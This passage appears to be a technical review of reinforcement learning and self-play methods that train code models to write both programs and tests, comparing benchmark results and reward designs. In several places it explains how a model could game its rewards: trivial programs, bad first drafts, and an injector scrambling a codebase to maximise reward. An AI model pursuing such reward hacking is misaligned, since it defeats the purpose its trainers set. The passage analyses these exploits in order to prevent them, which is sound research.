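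Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a piece of text with every reward that follows it, so the model could earn more reward by writing a trivial program that is easy to write valid tests for. Jin and colleagues prevent this by never crediting a program for the tests that come after it, though they do credit tests for the next program's improvement. They also give the first program no credit for later improvements, so training doesn't encourage the model to write a bad first program just to leave room for improvement.

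Suppose the trusted tests are t1 and t2, and the first program is B, with a pass rate of 0.5. If the model writes t4, the test is valid and earns a reward of 1, but B passes it, so the model learns nothing and writes B again. If the model writes t2 instead, the test also earns 1, and the interpreter shows that B returned 5 where the test expected 3. If the model then writes A, the pass rate rises by 0.5, so the total reward for t2 is 1.5. The final reward is also higher, 6 instead of 3.5.

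A test's own reward depends only on its validity, so t2 can earn more only through the repair that follows. If the first program is already correct, no repair can follow, and t4 earns as much as t2. CURE's reward can be higher for t2 without a later repair, but it needs both correct and incorrect samples.

LiveCodeBench is a benchmark that keeps adding recent competition problems. Jin and colleagues report that ReVeal solved 34.8% of its problems from early 2025 with the first program and 38.7% after 25 turns. Ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting model reached 32.8% with single attempts. When the ordinarily trained model used the same repair loop, it solved 33.4% with its first program and 33.0% after eight turns, so the loop alone did not help it. On CodeContests, ReVeal solved 33.6% after 25 turns, compared with 21.0% for ordinary training with single attempts.

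The share of correct tests rose from about 50% to nearly 88% during training. But the model's instructions are to start by copying any sample tests in the task description, and competition problems usually include some. Some of the correct tests may therefore be copies of tests that people wrote.

The contribution of each reward is less clear. After eight turns on LiveCodeBench, the model trained on the final reward alone scored 36.1%. Adding the reward for program improvements raised the score to 38.0%, and adding the validity reward as well gave 37.7%. On CodeContests the three figures were 27.4%, 28.2% and 30.4%, so rewarding valid tests directly helped on CodeContests but made no clear difference on LiveCodeBench.

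ReVeal uses more external ground truth than CURE. Each of its 11,151 training problems needs a reference solution as well as trusted tests, and Jin and colleagues discarded problems whose reference solution failed the problem's tests.

### CoVer: rewarding tests for information

CURE sorts solutions into correct and incorrect, which gives the tester little to learn from when no solution is fully correct. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) instead gives each solution a score y, the fraction of trusted tests it passes. Its system, CoVer, also uses y as the coder's reward. One model plays both roles, as in CURE.

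A test earns the mutual information between its column in the matrix and y. This measures how much a program's pass or failure on the test reveals about its score. If e is the result of the test (0 or 1) and v is a value of y, then

I = Σ P(e, v) log [P(e, v) / (P(e) P(v))]

where the sum runs over all combinations of e and v, and the probabilities are shares of the sampled solutions. Mutual information ignores direction, so a test that only bad programs pass can score as high as one that only good programs pass. CoVer therefore sets the reward to 0 unless the covariance is positive, meaning that programs with higher scores tend to pass.

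With t1 and t2 as the trusted tests, programs A, B and C score 1, 0.5 and 0. CoVer gives t1 and t2 a reward of 0.64 each. Test t4 earns 0 because every program passes it, and t3 earns 0 because its covariance is negative. CURE rewarded t2 twice as much as t1 and penalized t3 far more than t4, but CoVer makes neither distinction. However, CoVer always gives 0 to a test that every program fails, so it avoids CURE's problem with tasks that have no correct sample.

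With only 16 solutions, the graded score can let a flawed test earn almost as much as a perfect one. In one of the paper's examples, all eight correct programs pass a test, and so does one of the eight incorrect programs. The test earned 0.685, where a perfect split would earn 0.693. If y recorded only correct or incorrect, the same test would earn about 0.50. The incorrect program that passed can be identified by its graded score, so the calculation counts its pass as predictable instead of as an error. If every program had a different score, any test that split the programs evenly would earn the maximum, as long as the covariance was positive, however small.

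CoVer also removes repetitive tests. The model writes 32 tests per task, and CoVer keeps 16, preferring tests with unique inputs and then tests with unique columns of pass/fail results. In one case, the same two of 16 programs failed both a test of the third term of a Fibonacci-like sequence and a test of the fourth term, so CoVer kept only one of the tests. Using all 32 tests lowered the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model from 35.9% to 34.3%.

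Nunez and Najafirad justify the rule about inputs by arguing that tests with the same input always have the same column, which is true only if the tests also have the same expected output. The rule pushes both t2 and t3 down the ranking because they share an input, even though their expected outputs differ. An input for which the tester writes conflicting expected outputs may be one of the most useful to examine.

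CoVer used the same five benchmarks as CURE, though some of the problems differed. It raised average one-shot accuracy from 30.2% to 35.9% at 7 billion parameters and from 35.8% to 42.9% at 14 billion. It also raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 19.4% to 28.3%, so the method is not specific to Qwen models.

CoVer's lead over CURE is much less certain, at 1.4 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger. A second training run of CoVer differed from the first by 0.6 and 0.35 points. Nunez and Najafirad took CURE's figures from its own paper, where two of the test sets have different sizes. They evaluated CoVer by always taking the model's most likely next token, while Wang and colleagues averaged 16 runs.

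CoVer's tests help distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. On held-out problems, solutions that passed all 16 tests were correct 86.8% of the time, and solutions that passed three or fewer were correct 4.2% of the time. One incorrect program that passed all 16 was supposed to copy one list into another, but it made both names refer to the same list. This error appears only when a test copies a list, changes one of the two lists and then queries the other. None of the 16 tests combined those steps, so they missed the error, and the program failed four of the eight trusted tests.

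CoVer needs at least one trusted test per task but no reference solution. With only one trusted test, y can only be 0 or 1, so the advantage of a graded score disappears.

### What training one role does for the other

When Wang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model only as a coder, it got no better at writing accurate tests. It was therefore worse at choosing among its own solutions than the model trained with full CURE.

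In the other direction, training the tester seems to help the coder somewhat, even when the tests play no part in the coder's reward. CoVer's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 33.5% when Nunez and Najafirad trained only the coder, and 35.9% when they trained both roles. With a simpler tester reward, it reached 33.9%, barely better than training only the coder. They define this simpler reward once as whether all correct programs pass and once as the share of all programs that pass, so it is unclear which one they tested.

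Jin and colleagues separated the roles after training by pairing ReVeal with its untrained starting model. The results on LiveCodeBench were:

| Coder | Tester | First program (%) | After eight turns (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| untrained | untrained | 28.4 | 31.8 |
| untrained | ReVeal | 29.0 | 33.8 |
| ReVeal | untrained | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| ReVeal | ReVeal | 34.8 | 37.7 |

After eight turns, the trained tester adds 2.0 points with the untrained coder and 0.9 with the trained one. The trained coder adds 5.0 points with the untrained tester and 3.9 with the trained one. Most of the improvement in this table therefore comes from the coder, although Jin and colleagues describe explicit training in verification as the key to gains over many turns. Because both roles share weights, learning to write tests may also have improved the coder, and swapping models after training cannot measure that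 effect.

CoVer's comparison does measure it, but training both roles took 72 GPU-hours, while training the coder alone took 46. Nunez and Najafirad report no coder-only run of 72 GPU-hours, so longer training of the coder might have closed part of the 2.4-point gap.

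## Can the loop run with no trusted tests?

Several groups have improved small code models using only tests that the models wrote themselves. Without trusted tests, the training signal has to come from agreement between solutions and tests, so the results depend on how well agreement predicts correctness.

### Sol-Ver: training on what agrees

Before training, Lin and colleagues measured how well Llama 3.1 8B wrote code and tests on MBPP. The model solved 38.6% of the problems, but the dataset's own solutions passed only 18.6% of the test suites it wrote. Part of this gap arises because one wrong test makes a whole suite wrong. The gap is smaller when tests are counted individually, with the model's code passing 44.2% of the trusted tests and the dataset's solutions passing 37.6% of the model's tests.

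Asking the model to reason step by step, and keeping the most common of several predicted outputs, raised the share of correct test suites to 31.4%. But when Lin and colleagues used the tests to choose among several of the model's own solutions to each problem, accuracy fell from 38.6% to 35.0%.

Sol-Ver trains on solutions and tests of this quality, but only when a solution passes every test for its task. The model writes 103,280 task descriptions inspired by snippets of open-source code, then writes solutions and tests for them. If at least one solution passes all of a task's tests, Sol-Ver treats that solution and the tests as correct. Only 45% of tasks met this condition in the first round, and Sol-Ver dropped the rest. This filtering may explain why training on the tests helped even though using them to choose among solutions did not, since a method that chooses among solutions must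 answer every problem. Sol-Ver also picks tests with varied expected outputs, so that a program that always returns `True` can't pass them all.

Each round has two training steps. The first fine-tunes the model on the matching solutions and tests. The second uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Suppose program A passes a suite that contains t1 and t2, but program B fails t2. A becomes the preferred solution and B the rejected one. To train the tester, Sol-Ver takes the model's predicted outputs for [5,5,3] and marks 3 as preferred over 5. If the suite had contained t3 instead of t2, B would have passed and A would have failed, and both preferences would have been wrong.

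The results after each of three rounds were:

| Measure (%) | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP, problems solved | 38.6 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| MBPP, correct expected outputs | 42.7 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, problems solved | 18.2 | 26.0 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, correct expected outputs | 20.1 | 37.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. On LiveCodeBench, fine-tuning alone raised the model's score from 18.2% to 24.9%. The starting model had no instruction tuning, so some of that gain may come from learning to answer programming questions in the expected format.

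The paper reports an average relative improvement of 19.63% in code generation, but it calculates the LiveCodeBench part of that average by dividing the gain by the final score. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual, gives an average of about 28%. The paper's 17.49% figure for test generation is the average relative fall in how often wrong programs pass the tests, not a rise in the share of correct tests.

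Lin and colleagues also tried looser filters for the preference step. Accepting solutions with any pass rate above zero increased the number of pairs from 12,525 to 25,525, but the model then solved only 36.0% of MBPP, less than before training. Requiring a pass rate above 75% worked about as well as requiring a 100% pass rate.

### Three ways to guess which solutions are right

Requiring a perfect match wastes many tasks. A selector can also use partial agreement, and researchers have mainly used three rules.

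MaxPass picks the solutions that pass the most tests, as best-of-N does. It relies on most tests being correct, or at least on wrong programs gaining less from the wrong tests than they lose on the correct ones. In the running example's matrix, A and B tie for the most tests passed, so MaxPass picks both.

CodeT puts solutions that pass exactly the same tests into one group. A group's score is the number of its solutions multiplied by the number of tests they pass. Chen and colleagues assumed that the model samples solutions and tests independently, and that two wrong solutions rarely agree by chance. On the running matrix, every group has one member, so A and B tie again with scores of 3 and C scores 2. If the coder writes A five times and B twice, A's group scores 15 and B's scores 6. If the coder writes B more often than A, CodeT picks B.

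*B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives a case where the first two rules disagree. The task is to return the sum of two numbers, and two of the five tests are wrong. Two correct programs pass the same three tests, while a wrong program passes four, including both wrong tests. MaxPass therefore picks the wrong program. CodeT scores the correct pair 6 and the wrong program 4, so it picks a correct program.

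The third rule, also called B4, estimates which explanation of the matrix is most probable. It takes each group in turn and supposes that its members are the correct solutions. The tests they pass must then be the correct tests, and every other solution and test is wrong. This fixes four counts:

- how many of the solutions are correct
- how many of the tests are correct
- how often wrong solutions pass correct tests
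- how often wrong solutions pass wrong tests

Each count is n successes out of m, and the underlying rate is unknown. B4 averages over the possible rates, which gives a factor of B(n + a, m − n + b), where B is the Beta function and a and b describe the researcher's prior beliefs about the rate. The group's score is the product of the four factors. Chen and colleagues chose a and b so that B4 favours large groups and assumes a wrong solution is very unlikely to pass a wrong test.

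That last belief leads B4 to the wrong program on the running matrix. If A is correct, the only wrong test is t3, and both wrong programs pass it. If B is correct, the only wrong test is t2, and one of the two wrong programs passes it. With a = 1 and b = 10,000 for the fourth count, its factor favours B by 5,000 to 1, and none of the other three factors favours A. B4 therefore picks B, whereas MaxPass and CodeT had a tie. The expected output in t3 is the maximum, which both B and C return on [5,5,3], so the wrong programs agree with the wrong test far more often than B4 assumes.

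Three programs are very few for a statistical method, and B4 does better on real samples. Chen and colleagues report an average relative improvement of up to 12% over the strongest simpler rule, and 50% in the hardest setting, where few solutions are correct.

More exact mathematics is unlikely to improve B4 further. B4 approximates the probability that a solution is correct, and *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) calculates it exactly. With the default settings, the exact calculation never changed the choice in 2,421 comparisons on one archive of matrices or in 4,035 on another. Any improvement has to come from better prior beliefs or better tests.

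### ZeroCoder: turning the guess into rewards

ZeroCoder, by Fan and colleagues, puts a selector inside the training loop. For each task, one model writes eight solutions and eight tests, the selector picks the solutions that are probably correct, and the rewards are based on that choice. ZeroCoder trains on the 5,000 problems in the training split of APPS, a programming dataset, but does not use the tests that come with them.

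Before training starts, ZeroCoder discards tasks whose execution matrix has too little variety, as measured by its rank. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row can be built by adding and scaling the others. A matrix of all passes has rank 1, and a matrix of all failures has rank 0. The matrix in the running example has rank 3, since none of its rows is a combination of the others. Fan and colleagues keep tasks with a rank of at least 2, which left 990 to 1,396 of the 5,000, depending on the model. Results improved and then worsened as they raised the threshold. At a threshold of 4, 217 to 428 tasks remained.

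Rank doesn't show which solutions are correct. If the tester had written only t3 and t4, the matrix would have rank 2 and pass the filter, even though the only informative test is wrong. The filter can also discard useful tasks, because if correct programs pass every test and wrong ones crash on all of them, the tests separate the programs perfectly but the rank is only 1.

The coder's reward is 1 for each solution the selector picks and 0 for the others. With MaxPass on the running matrix, A and B each earn 1 and C earns 0.

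The tester's reward has three parts. ZeroCoder draws one solution s at random from those the selector picked, and computes

reward = agreement + λ × mutation score + format

Agreement is 1 if s passes the test and 0 if it fails. The mutation score is higher when more faulty copies of s fail the test. Format is −1 if the test can't run and 0 otherwise. Agreement alone would rate t4 as highly as t2. The mutation score is meant to prevent this, but a test that every program fails still gets the full mutation score.

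The weight λ rises during training according to

λ = 1.25 − 0.25 cos(πk/K)

where k is the current step and K is the total number of steps. It starts at 1.0 and ends at 1.5. The idea is that the tester should first learn to write valid tests and then learn to write demanding ones.

MaxPass picks both A and B, so ZeroCoder could check the tests against either. The table uses the three faulty copies of A from the earlier example and two copies of B with the index −2 changed to −1 or −3.

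| Test | s is A, λ = 1.0 | s is A, λ = 1.5 | s is B, λ = 1.0 | s is B, λ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t1 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| t2 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| t3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| t4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If ZeroCoder draws A, the best test earns the most and the wrong test, t3, earns the least. If it draws B, t3 earns two to three times as much as t2. So when the selector makes a mistake, the coder learns to write B and the tester learns to write tests that B passes.

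CURE updates the coder and the tester in the same round. ZeroCoder updates the coder in one step and the tester in the next because the two share weights. If both were updated in the same round, the first update would change those weights, and the samples for the second would come from an outdated version of the model.

### What ZeroCoder gained

The main comparison uses Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Fan and colleagues trained it only as a coder, once on tests it had written before training and once on tests it wrote during training. In both cases, a solution earned a reward of 1 only if it passed every test. They then trained the model in both roles with each selector. The two B4 versions differ in how strongly they assume that wrong solutions fail wrong tests.

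| Training, with no trusted tests | Average code score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 34.7 |
| Coder only, tests written before training | 31.1 |
| Coder only, tests written during training | 32.9 |
| Both roles, MaxPass | 35.1 |
| Both roles, CodeT | 36.3 |
| Both roles, B4 with b = 10,000 | 39.8 |
| Both roles, B4 with b = 100,000 | 36.3 |

Training only the coder made the model worse, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the tester has to improve too. But the coder-only runs also lacked a selector. About 69% of the untrained model's MBPP tests were valid. If the same share held in training and errors were independent, all eight tests would be valid for only about 5% of tasks. On most of the others, a correct program would get a reward of 0. None of the reported runs combines a selector with an untrained tester, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from training the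 tester.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. A tenfold change in one prior setting moves the score by 3.5 points, more than the gap between MaxPass and CodeT. The average gives equal weight to six groups of problems, two of which have only 60 problems each, so solving ten more problems in one of those groups raises the average by almost 3 points.

Over all three models and all four selector settings, code scores rose by 8.6% and test scores by 58.2%, relative to the untrained models. The second figure depends heavily on the smallest model:

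| Model | Code score (%) | Test score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.0 → 19.4 | 17.6 → 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4 → 34.1 | 49.8 → 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 34.7 → 36.9 | 43.6 → 50.9 |

These are averages over the four selector settings, and the test score is the average of validity and mutation score. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got much better at writing tests but barely better at writing code. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern. If better tests mainly drove the coder's improvement, larger gains in test score should come with larger gains in coding score, and across these models they don't.

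### Selector drift

Each selector makes a fixed assumption about how reliable the solutions and tests are, but training changes that reliability. An assumption that fits the untrained model may not fit it after 100 training steps. Fan and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy "selector drift".

The noise rate is the share of selected solutions that fail the official APPS tests, which training never used. To measure it, they ran the selectors on 300 random training tasks at successive checkpoints. For the fixed selectors, the noise rate fluctuated during training and sometimes rose.

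The repair needs 10 tasks, each with a reference solution and trusted tests. Before every training step, the current model writes solutions and tests for these tasks. A modified selector, Dynamic B4, then tries 80 combinations of prior settings and keeps the one whose chosen solutions most often pass the trusted tests. This step takes 2% of the training time, compared with 48% for running solutions on tests and 36% for running the faulty copies.

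Ten labelled tasks are too few to tune the settings finely. Each of the 80 combinations gets between 0 and 10 tasks right, so there are only 11 possible scores and many combinations must tie. The tasks can still rule out settings that have stopped working, which may be all that is needed. Using 50 or 100 labelled tasks gave similar results.

The 7-billion-parameter model reached 42.2% with Dynamic B4 and 43.2% when the same training used trusted solutions and tests for every task. The two figures were 35.8% and 35.4% for Qwen3-4B, and 21.1% and 21.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

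The 10 labelled tasks also supply correct rewards directly, so Fan and colleagues gave the fixed selectors the same tasks as a control. The best of them, CodeT, reached 37.4% with the 7-billion-parameter model. B4 with b = 10,000 scored 37.1%, down from the 39.8% it scored without labels. Ten correctly labelled tasks should not make a model worse, so this drop probably reflects chance differences between training runs. Dynamic B4's 4.8-point lead over CodeT is larger than that 2.7-point drop, but not by a wide margin.

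Fan and colleagues also removed the mutation score from the tester's reward in the version with 10 labelled tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model's code score fell from 42.2% to 35.3%, barely above its 34.7% before training. The 4- and 1.5-billion-parameter models' scores fell by 2.5 and 1.9 points. Fan and colleagues suggest that without the mutation score, the tester drifts toward trivial tests. But the 7-billion-parameter model's test score fell only from 54.1% to 51.9%, which seems too little to explain the drop of almost 7 points in its code score.

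### CoSPlay: improving the answers instead of the weights

The same signals can help a model without further training. For each problem, CoSPlay keeps a pool of 16 solutions and another of 16 tests, and improves both for up to five rounds before it gives an answer.

The model starts by listing possible approaches and the ways each could fail. Half of the test inputs target these failures, and the other half are random valid inputs. For each input, the model predicts the output four times, and CoSPlay keeps the test only if at least three predictions agree. Each round then has four steps:

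1. Replace every program that fails all the tests.
2. Rewrite the test with the lowest pass rate above zero, since a test that suits only a few programs may share their mistake.
3. Take the test with the highest pass rate below 100%, and ask the model to repair every program that fails it.
4. Replace tests that every program passes or every program fails.

These rules treat popular programs and tests as probably correct. In the running matrix, t2 has the lowest pass rate, so CoSPlay would rewrite the only test that exposes B. Tests t1 and t3 tie for the highest pass rate below 100%. If CoSPlay used t3, it would ask the model to repair program A, which is already correct. The vote on expected outputs makes such a matrix less likely, because t2 and t3 would rarely both win three votes out of four.

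*CoSPlay* derives the same condition as CURE. Passing more tests indicates a better program only if the share of correct tests is above p_00 / (1 − p_01 + p_00), which is equivalent to μ > 0. If a model is too weak for a problem, its share of correct tests can fall below this threshold, and more rounds then won't reliably help. A very strong model has little to repair, so new samples mostly add random variation.

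Across four benchmarks, CoSPlay raised the best-of-16 accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.1% to 33.2%. CURE, which trained the same model on trusted tests, reached 32.9%. Using CoSPlay's final tests to choose among the original model's solutions raised accuracy to 31.9%, so better tests account for most of the gain. Applying CodeT's rule alone to the original solutions and tests gave only 22.9%.

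The share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%. Some of this increase probably comes from discarding difficult inputs, because the model's predictions agree more often on simple ones. On Codeforces, the hardest of the four benchmarks, 85.0% of the final tests were correct, compared with 66.7% on LiveBench.

CoSPlay is one of the few methods here that researchers have tried on a very large model, the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2. Average best-of-16 accuracy rose from 65.7% to 68.2%. Most of that gain came from Codeforces, where accuracy rose from 39.3% to 50.0%. These figures are averages over three samples of 200 problems, 50 from each benchmark.

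### Reinforcement learning on the test problems themselves

Test-time reinforcement learning updates a model's weights using the problems the model has to solve. For mathematics, the reward is usually 1 if an answer matches the most common answer among the samples. Correct programs for the same problem can have completely different text, so comparing their text would not work. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) instead compares the programs' outputs, and uses the most common behaviour both to choose an answer and to train the model.

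*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds its reward in a similar way. The model writes 10 inputs for each problem but doesn't predict their outputs. It then writes 16 programs, which all run on these inputs and on any example inputs in the problem description. A program's score is the share of inputs on which it gives the most common output.

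Scoring programs by whether they match the majority output avoids wrong expected outputs from the tester, but the majority can be wrong too. On [5,5,3], program A returns 3 while B and C return 5. On [1,2,3], A and B return 2 while C returns 3. B is in the majority both times and scores 1, while A and C each score 0.5.

Xu and colleagues checked the scores against hidden tests from LiveCodeBench. Programs with a perfect score were wrong 44.2% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 51.9% for Qwen3-8B. Programs with a score of 0.5 or less were wrong more than 91% of the time for both models. They conclude that low agreement is a reliable sign of a bad program but high agreement doesn't show that a program is good. Low starting accuracy explains much of this difference. About 74% of Qwen3-4B's programs were wrong before training, so many programs with perfect scores would be wrong even if a perfect score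 were fairly strong evidence of correctness.

The ERPO training method ranks the 16 programs by score and makes the model less likely to write those in the bottom half. It ignores the top half, so it never rewards agreement. Penalties alone can make the model's output increasingly random, so ERPO adds another penalty when the randomness passes a fixed limit. A simpler method that penalized low scores without such a limit eventually collapsed.

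The results for Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench were:

| Training | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved at least once in 16 attempts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.0 | 34.4 |
| GRPO, rewarding agreement | 27.8 | 30.9 |
| GRPO, rewarding programs that pass the public tests | 33.8 | 35.4 |
| ERPO | 36.7 | 46.3 |

Rewarding agreement directly made the programs more alike, so 16 attempts solved fewer problems than before. ERPO did better than training on the public tests, even though those have correct expected outputs. Three separate training runs gave almost the same results.

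ERPO uses only the problem descriptions, but they come from the benchmark used to measure its progress. The model also improved on three sets of competition problems outside the training set, where the average share solved in one attempt rose from 13.8% to 25.4%. When Xu and colleagues trained the model separately on two benchmarks of more practical programming, the gains were smaller, from 35.5% to 39.2% on BigCodeBench and from 22.7% to 27.4% on DS-1000.

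Some of these gains may come from skill the model already had. Xu and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought, as did Fan and colleagues for ZeroCoder. Wang and colleagues left it on for CURE, and their Qwen3-4B averaged 63.4% before training, though on a different mix of benchmarks. If training without labels mainly teaches the model to reason longer in its ordinary answers, the gains could be much smaller with thinking mode on.

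## What changes when the model also invents the task?

Most of the loops described so far take their tasks from a dataset. Sol-Ver's model writes its own task descriptions, but training never rewards it for writing good ones. Several newer systems train a model to invent tasks as well as solve them, so the tasks can get harder as the model improves.

Inventing the task also lets the model avoid the oracle problem. If it breaks a working program, the original shows the correct behaviour. For example, it could delete the call to `set` from program A to produce program B. The task is then to repair B, with A as the reference solution.

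### Breaking working software

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* applies this idea to whole codebases. Researchers at Meta and two universities trained one model with 32 billion parameters to plant bugs in real software and then repair them. As the injector, the model starts with a codebase and its installed dependencies, and has to find out for itself how to run the tests. It then submits five files:

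- a patch (a set of edits) that introduces the bug
- a list of the test files that expose it
- a script that runs those tests
- a parser, which turns the script's output into a pass or a fail for each test
- a second patch that deletes or weakens some tests, so that the remaining ones no longer catch the bug

As the solver, the same model receives the codebase with both patches applied. Its instructions are the second patch in reverse, which shows the tests the injector removed, rather than a written bug report. Before scoring a repair, the system restores the listed test files to their original versions, so the solver can't pass by editing them. The system also erases the version history so the solver can't look up the correct code there. The solver's reward is 1 if every test passes and −1 if any fails.

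The injector chooses the tests that define the bug, but the test files must already exist in the codebase, so the expected outputs come from the software's developers. According to the paper, the method needs no human-written issue descriptions or test commands, but it still depends on tests that came with the software. That makes it much safer than a unified loop such as ZeroCoder, where the model makes up the expected outputs.

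A bug must pass seven checks before the solver sees it. Each one blocks a cheap way of submitting something that isn't a useful bug:

| What the system checks | Trick it blocks |
| --- | --- |
| The listed test files exist in the original codebase and include every file that the second patch changes | Writing new tests to suit the bug, or weakening a test that the system would not restore |
| The parser reliably gives a result for each named test | Submitting output that the system can't match to particular tests |
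| On the original code, the script produces enough passing tests | Using tests that no program can pass, such as `f([1,2,3]) == 99` |
| The bug patch changes a minimum number of files | Making one tiny edit |
| Enough of the passing tests fail once the bug is in place | Making a harmless edit, such as renaming a variable |
| Some of the failing tests pass again after the second patch | Hiding nothing, which would leave the solver without useful instructions |
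| Undoing the bug patch in any single file makes at least one failing test pass | Padding the patch with irrelevant edits to reach the minimum number of files |

The last check also rejects some real bugs. Suppose the injector breaks two files, and every failing test depends on both. Undoing the edits in either file alone leaves all those tests failing, so the check treats both files as irrelevant.

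None of the checks tests whether a programmer might plausibly have made the mistake. When the researchers just told the model to introduce bugs, it ended up making superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Telling it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing that instruction with one to undo selected changes from the version history worked best. Undoing an old bug fix brings back a mistake that somebody made. The researchers also turned the solver's failed repairs into new bugs for it to fix.

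### How hard should the bug be?

The injector's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that fully repair the bug:

- −1 if the bug fails any of the checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The solver typically makes eight attempts at each bug. The injector earns 0.775 if one attempt repairs the bug, 0.1 if four do, and −0.575 if seven do. The reward therefore favours hard bugs, but the injector earns −0.8 if no attempt succeeds.

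With only eight attempts, aiming for the hardest possible bug is risky. If the solver's true chance of success is 1/8, all eight attempts fail about 34% of the time, and the injector's expected reward is only 0.16. For a true chance p, the expected reward is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

This peaks at 0.37 when p is about 26%. The paper puts the best rate at around 20%.

The design of this reward made little difference. When the researchers replaced it with one that gave 1 to every bug that passed the checks and −1 to all others, the trained model did almost as well. They suspect that the injector can learn little from a single noisy number about what made a bug hard. Training the model in both roles mattered more. A model trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play improved less than one trained in both roles, and training only on planting bugs made the model worse at repairing them.

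The paper also works out how a very capable injector could exploit the reward. It could make the code fail at random at the ideal rate, then scramble the whole codebase so that the solver can't find the change. It could also stick to one narrow kind of task and keep making it longer, such as multiplying ever larger numbers. The injector would then earn the maximum reward while the solver learned nothing useful. These strategies are theoretical, and the researchers advise starting from varied real code and keeping the injector close to its original instructions.

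### How much it helped

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks whose tests have known faults. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same starting model on the same codebases in the usual way, with issue descriptions and tests supplied. The self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. The benchmarks describe issues in words, which the self-play training never did, so the model could apply what it had learned to a different kind of instruction.

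Other groups got smaller gains when they re-implemented the method on other models. In *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's SWE-bench Pro score rose from 27.7% to 29.1%. In *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 17.2% to 20.7%. Both groups had their own methods to promote, and neither matched the original training run, which used 512 GPUs. The original researchers also deliberately started from a version of their model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, which may have left more room for improvement.

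### Letting the program define the answer

A model can also invent tasks without any codebase. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model write a short program and an input for it. A Python interpreter runs the program on the input, and whatever comes out is the expected output. The program, input and output then give three kinds of task:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
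- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces that output.
- In induction, it sees some pairs of inputs and outputs, and writes a program that also has to work on pairs it hasn't seen.

The model receives a reward of 1 − s for proposing a task, where s is again the share of attempts that succeed. If s is 0 or 1, the reward is 0. Self-play SWE-RL adapted its reward from this one.

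When the model also invents the task, the oracle problem disappears because the program it proposes defines the answer. The right output for [5,5,3] is 3 if the model proposes program A and 5 if it proposes program B. Test t3 is wrong as a test of "return the second largest distinct value", but it correctly records what B does.

For the same reason, these tasks can't teach a model to meet a written specification. Someone who reads "second largest distinct value" has to work out what "distinct" implies for repeated numbers. In deduction and abduction, the solver is given the program, so there is nothing to interpret. In induction, it has to guess a rule from examples. Suppose it sees that [1,2,3] gives 2 and [4,6,5] gives 5. Program A, program B and a program that returns the median all fit both pairs. A hidden pair for [5,5,3] distinguishes A from the other two, but the expected output depends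 on which program the model happened to propose. No step checks that program against what a person wanted.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* objects more broadly that a person who could only experiment with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python, but would never learn the things in real codebases that the language doesn't imply.

Training on such tasks still improves models. Zhao and colleagues report average gains across mathematics and programming of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, so it must have gained about 5 in programming if the average weights the two equally. When Xiao and colleagues adapted the method to software repair, their model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.6% to 45.0% after two rounds, then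 fell to 44.4% after a third.

### Bugs that nobody would write

Tests can show that a program is broken, but not whether programmers are likely to make that mistake. Suppose a model adds a line to program A that returns 0 whenever the list adds up to 13. The modified program passes t1 and fails t2, just as program B does, even though B's mistake is common and almost nobody would make the other one.

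Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, studied what this does to training. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 900 Python tasks, each with a description, tests and a correct program. The model edits the correct program to create a bug, then makes four attempts to repair it. The reward for a bug is 1 if one, two or three of the four repairs succeed, and −0.2 if all or none do. The model invents only the bug, so any trouble must come from its choice of bugs and not from wrong tests.

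To measure the effect, Choi and colleagues built a benchmark in which the same 127 tasks appear with bugs from four sources. People planted one set, two language models each produced a set by accident while trying to solve the tasks, and people made the last set by editing a model's failed attempts. During plain self-play, the model's repair rate on these bugs rose at first and later fell, especially on the bugs people made or edited. The injected bugs kept getting harder, but practice on them stopped helping the model repair realistic ones.

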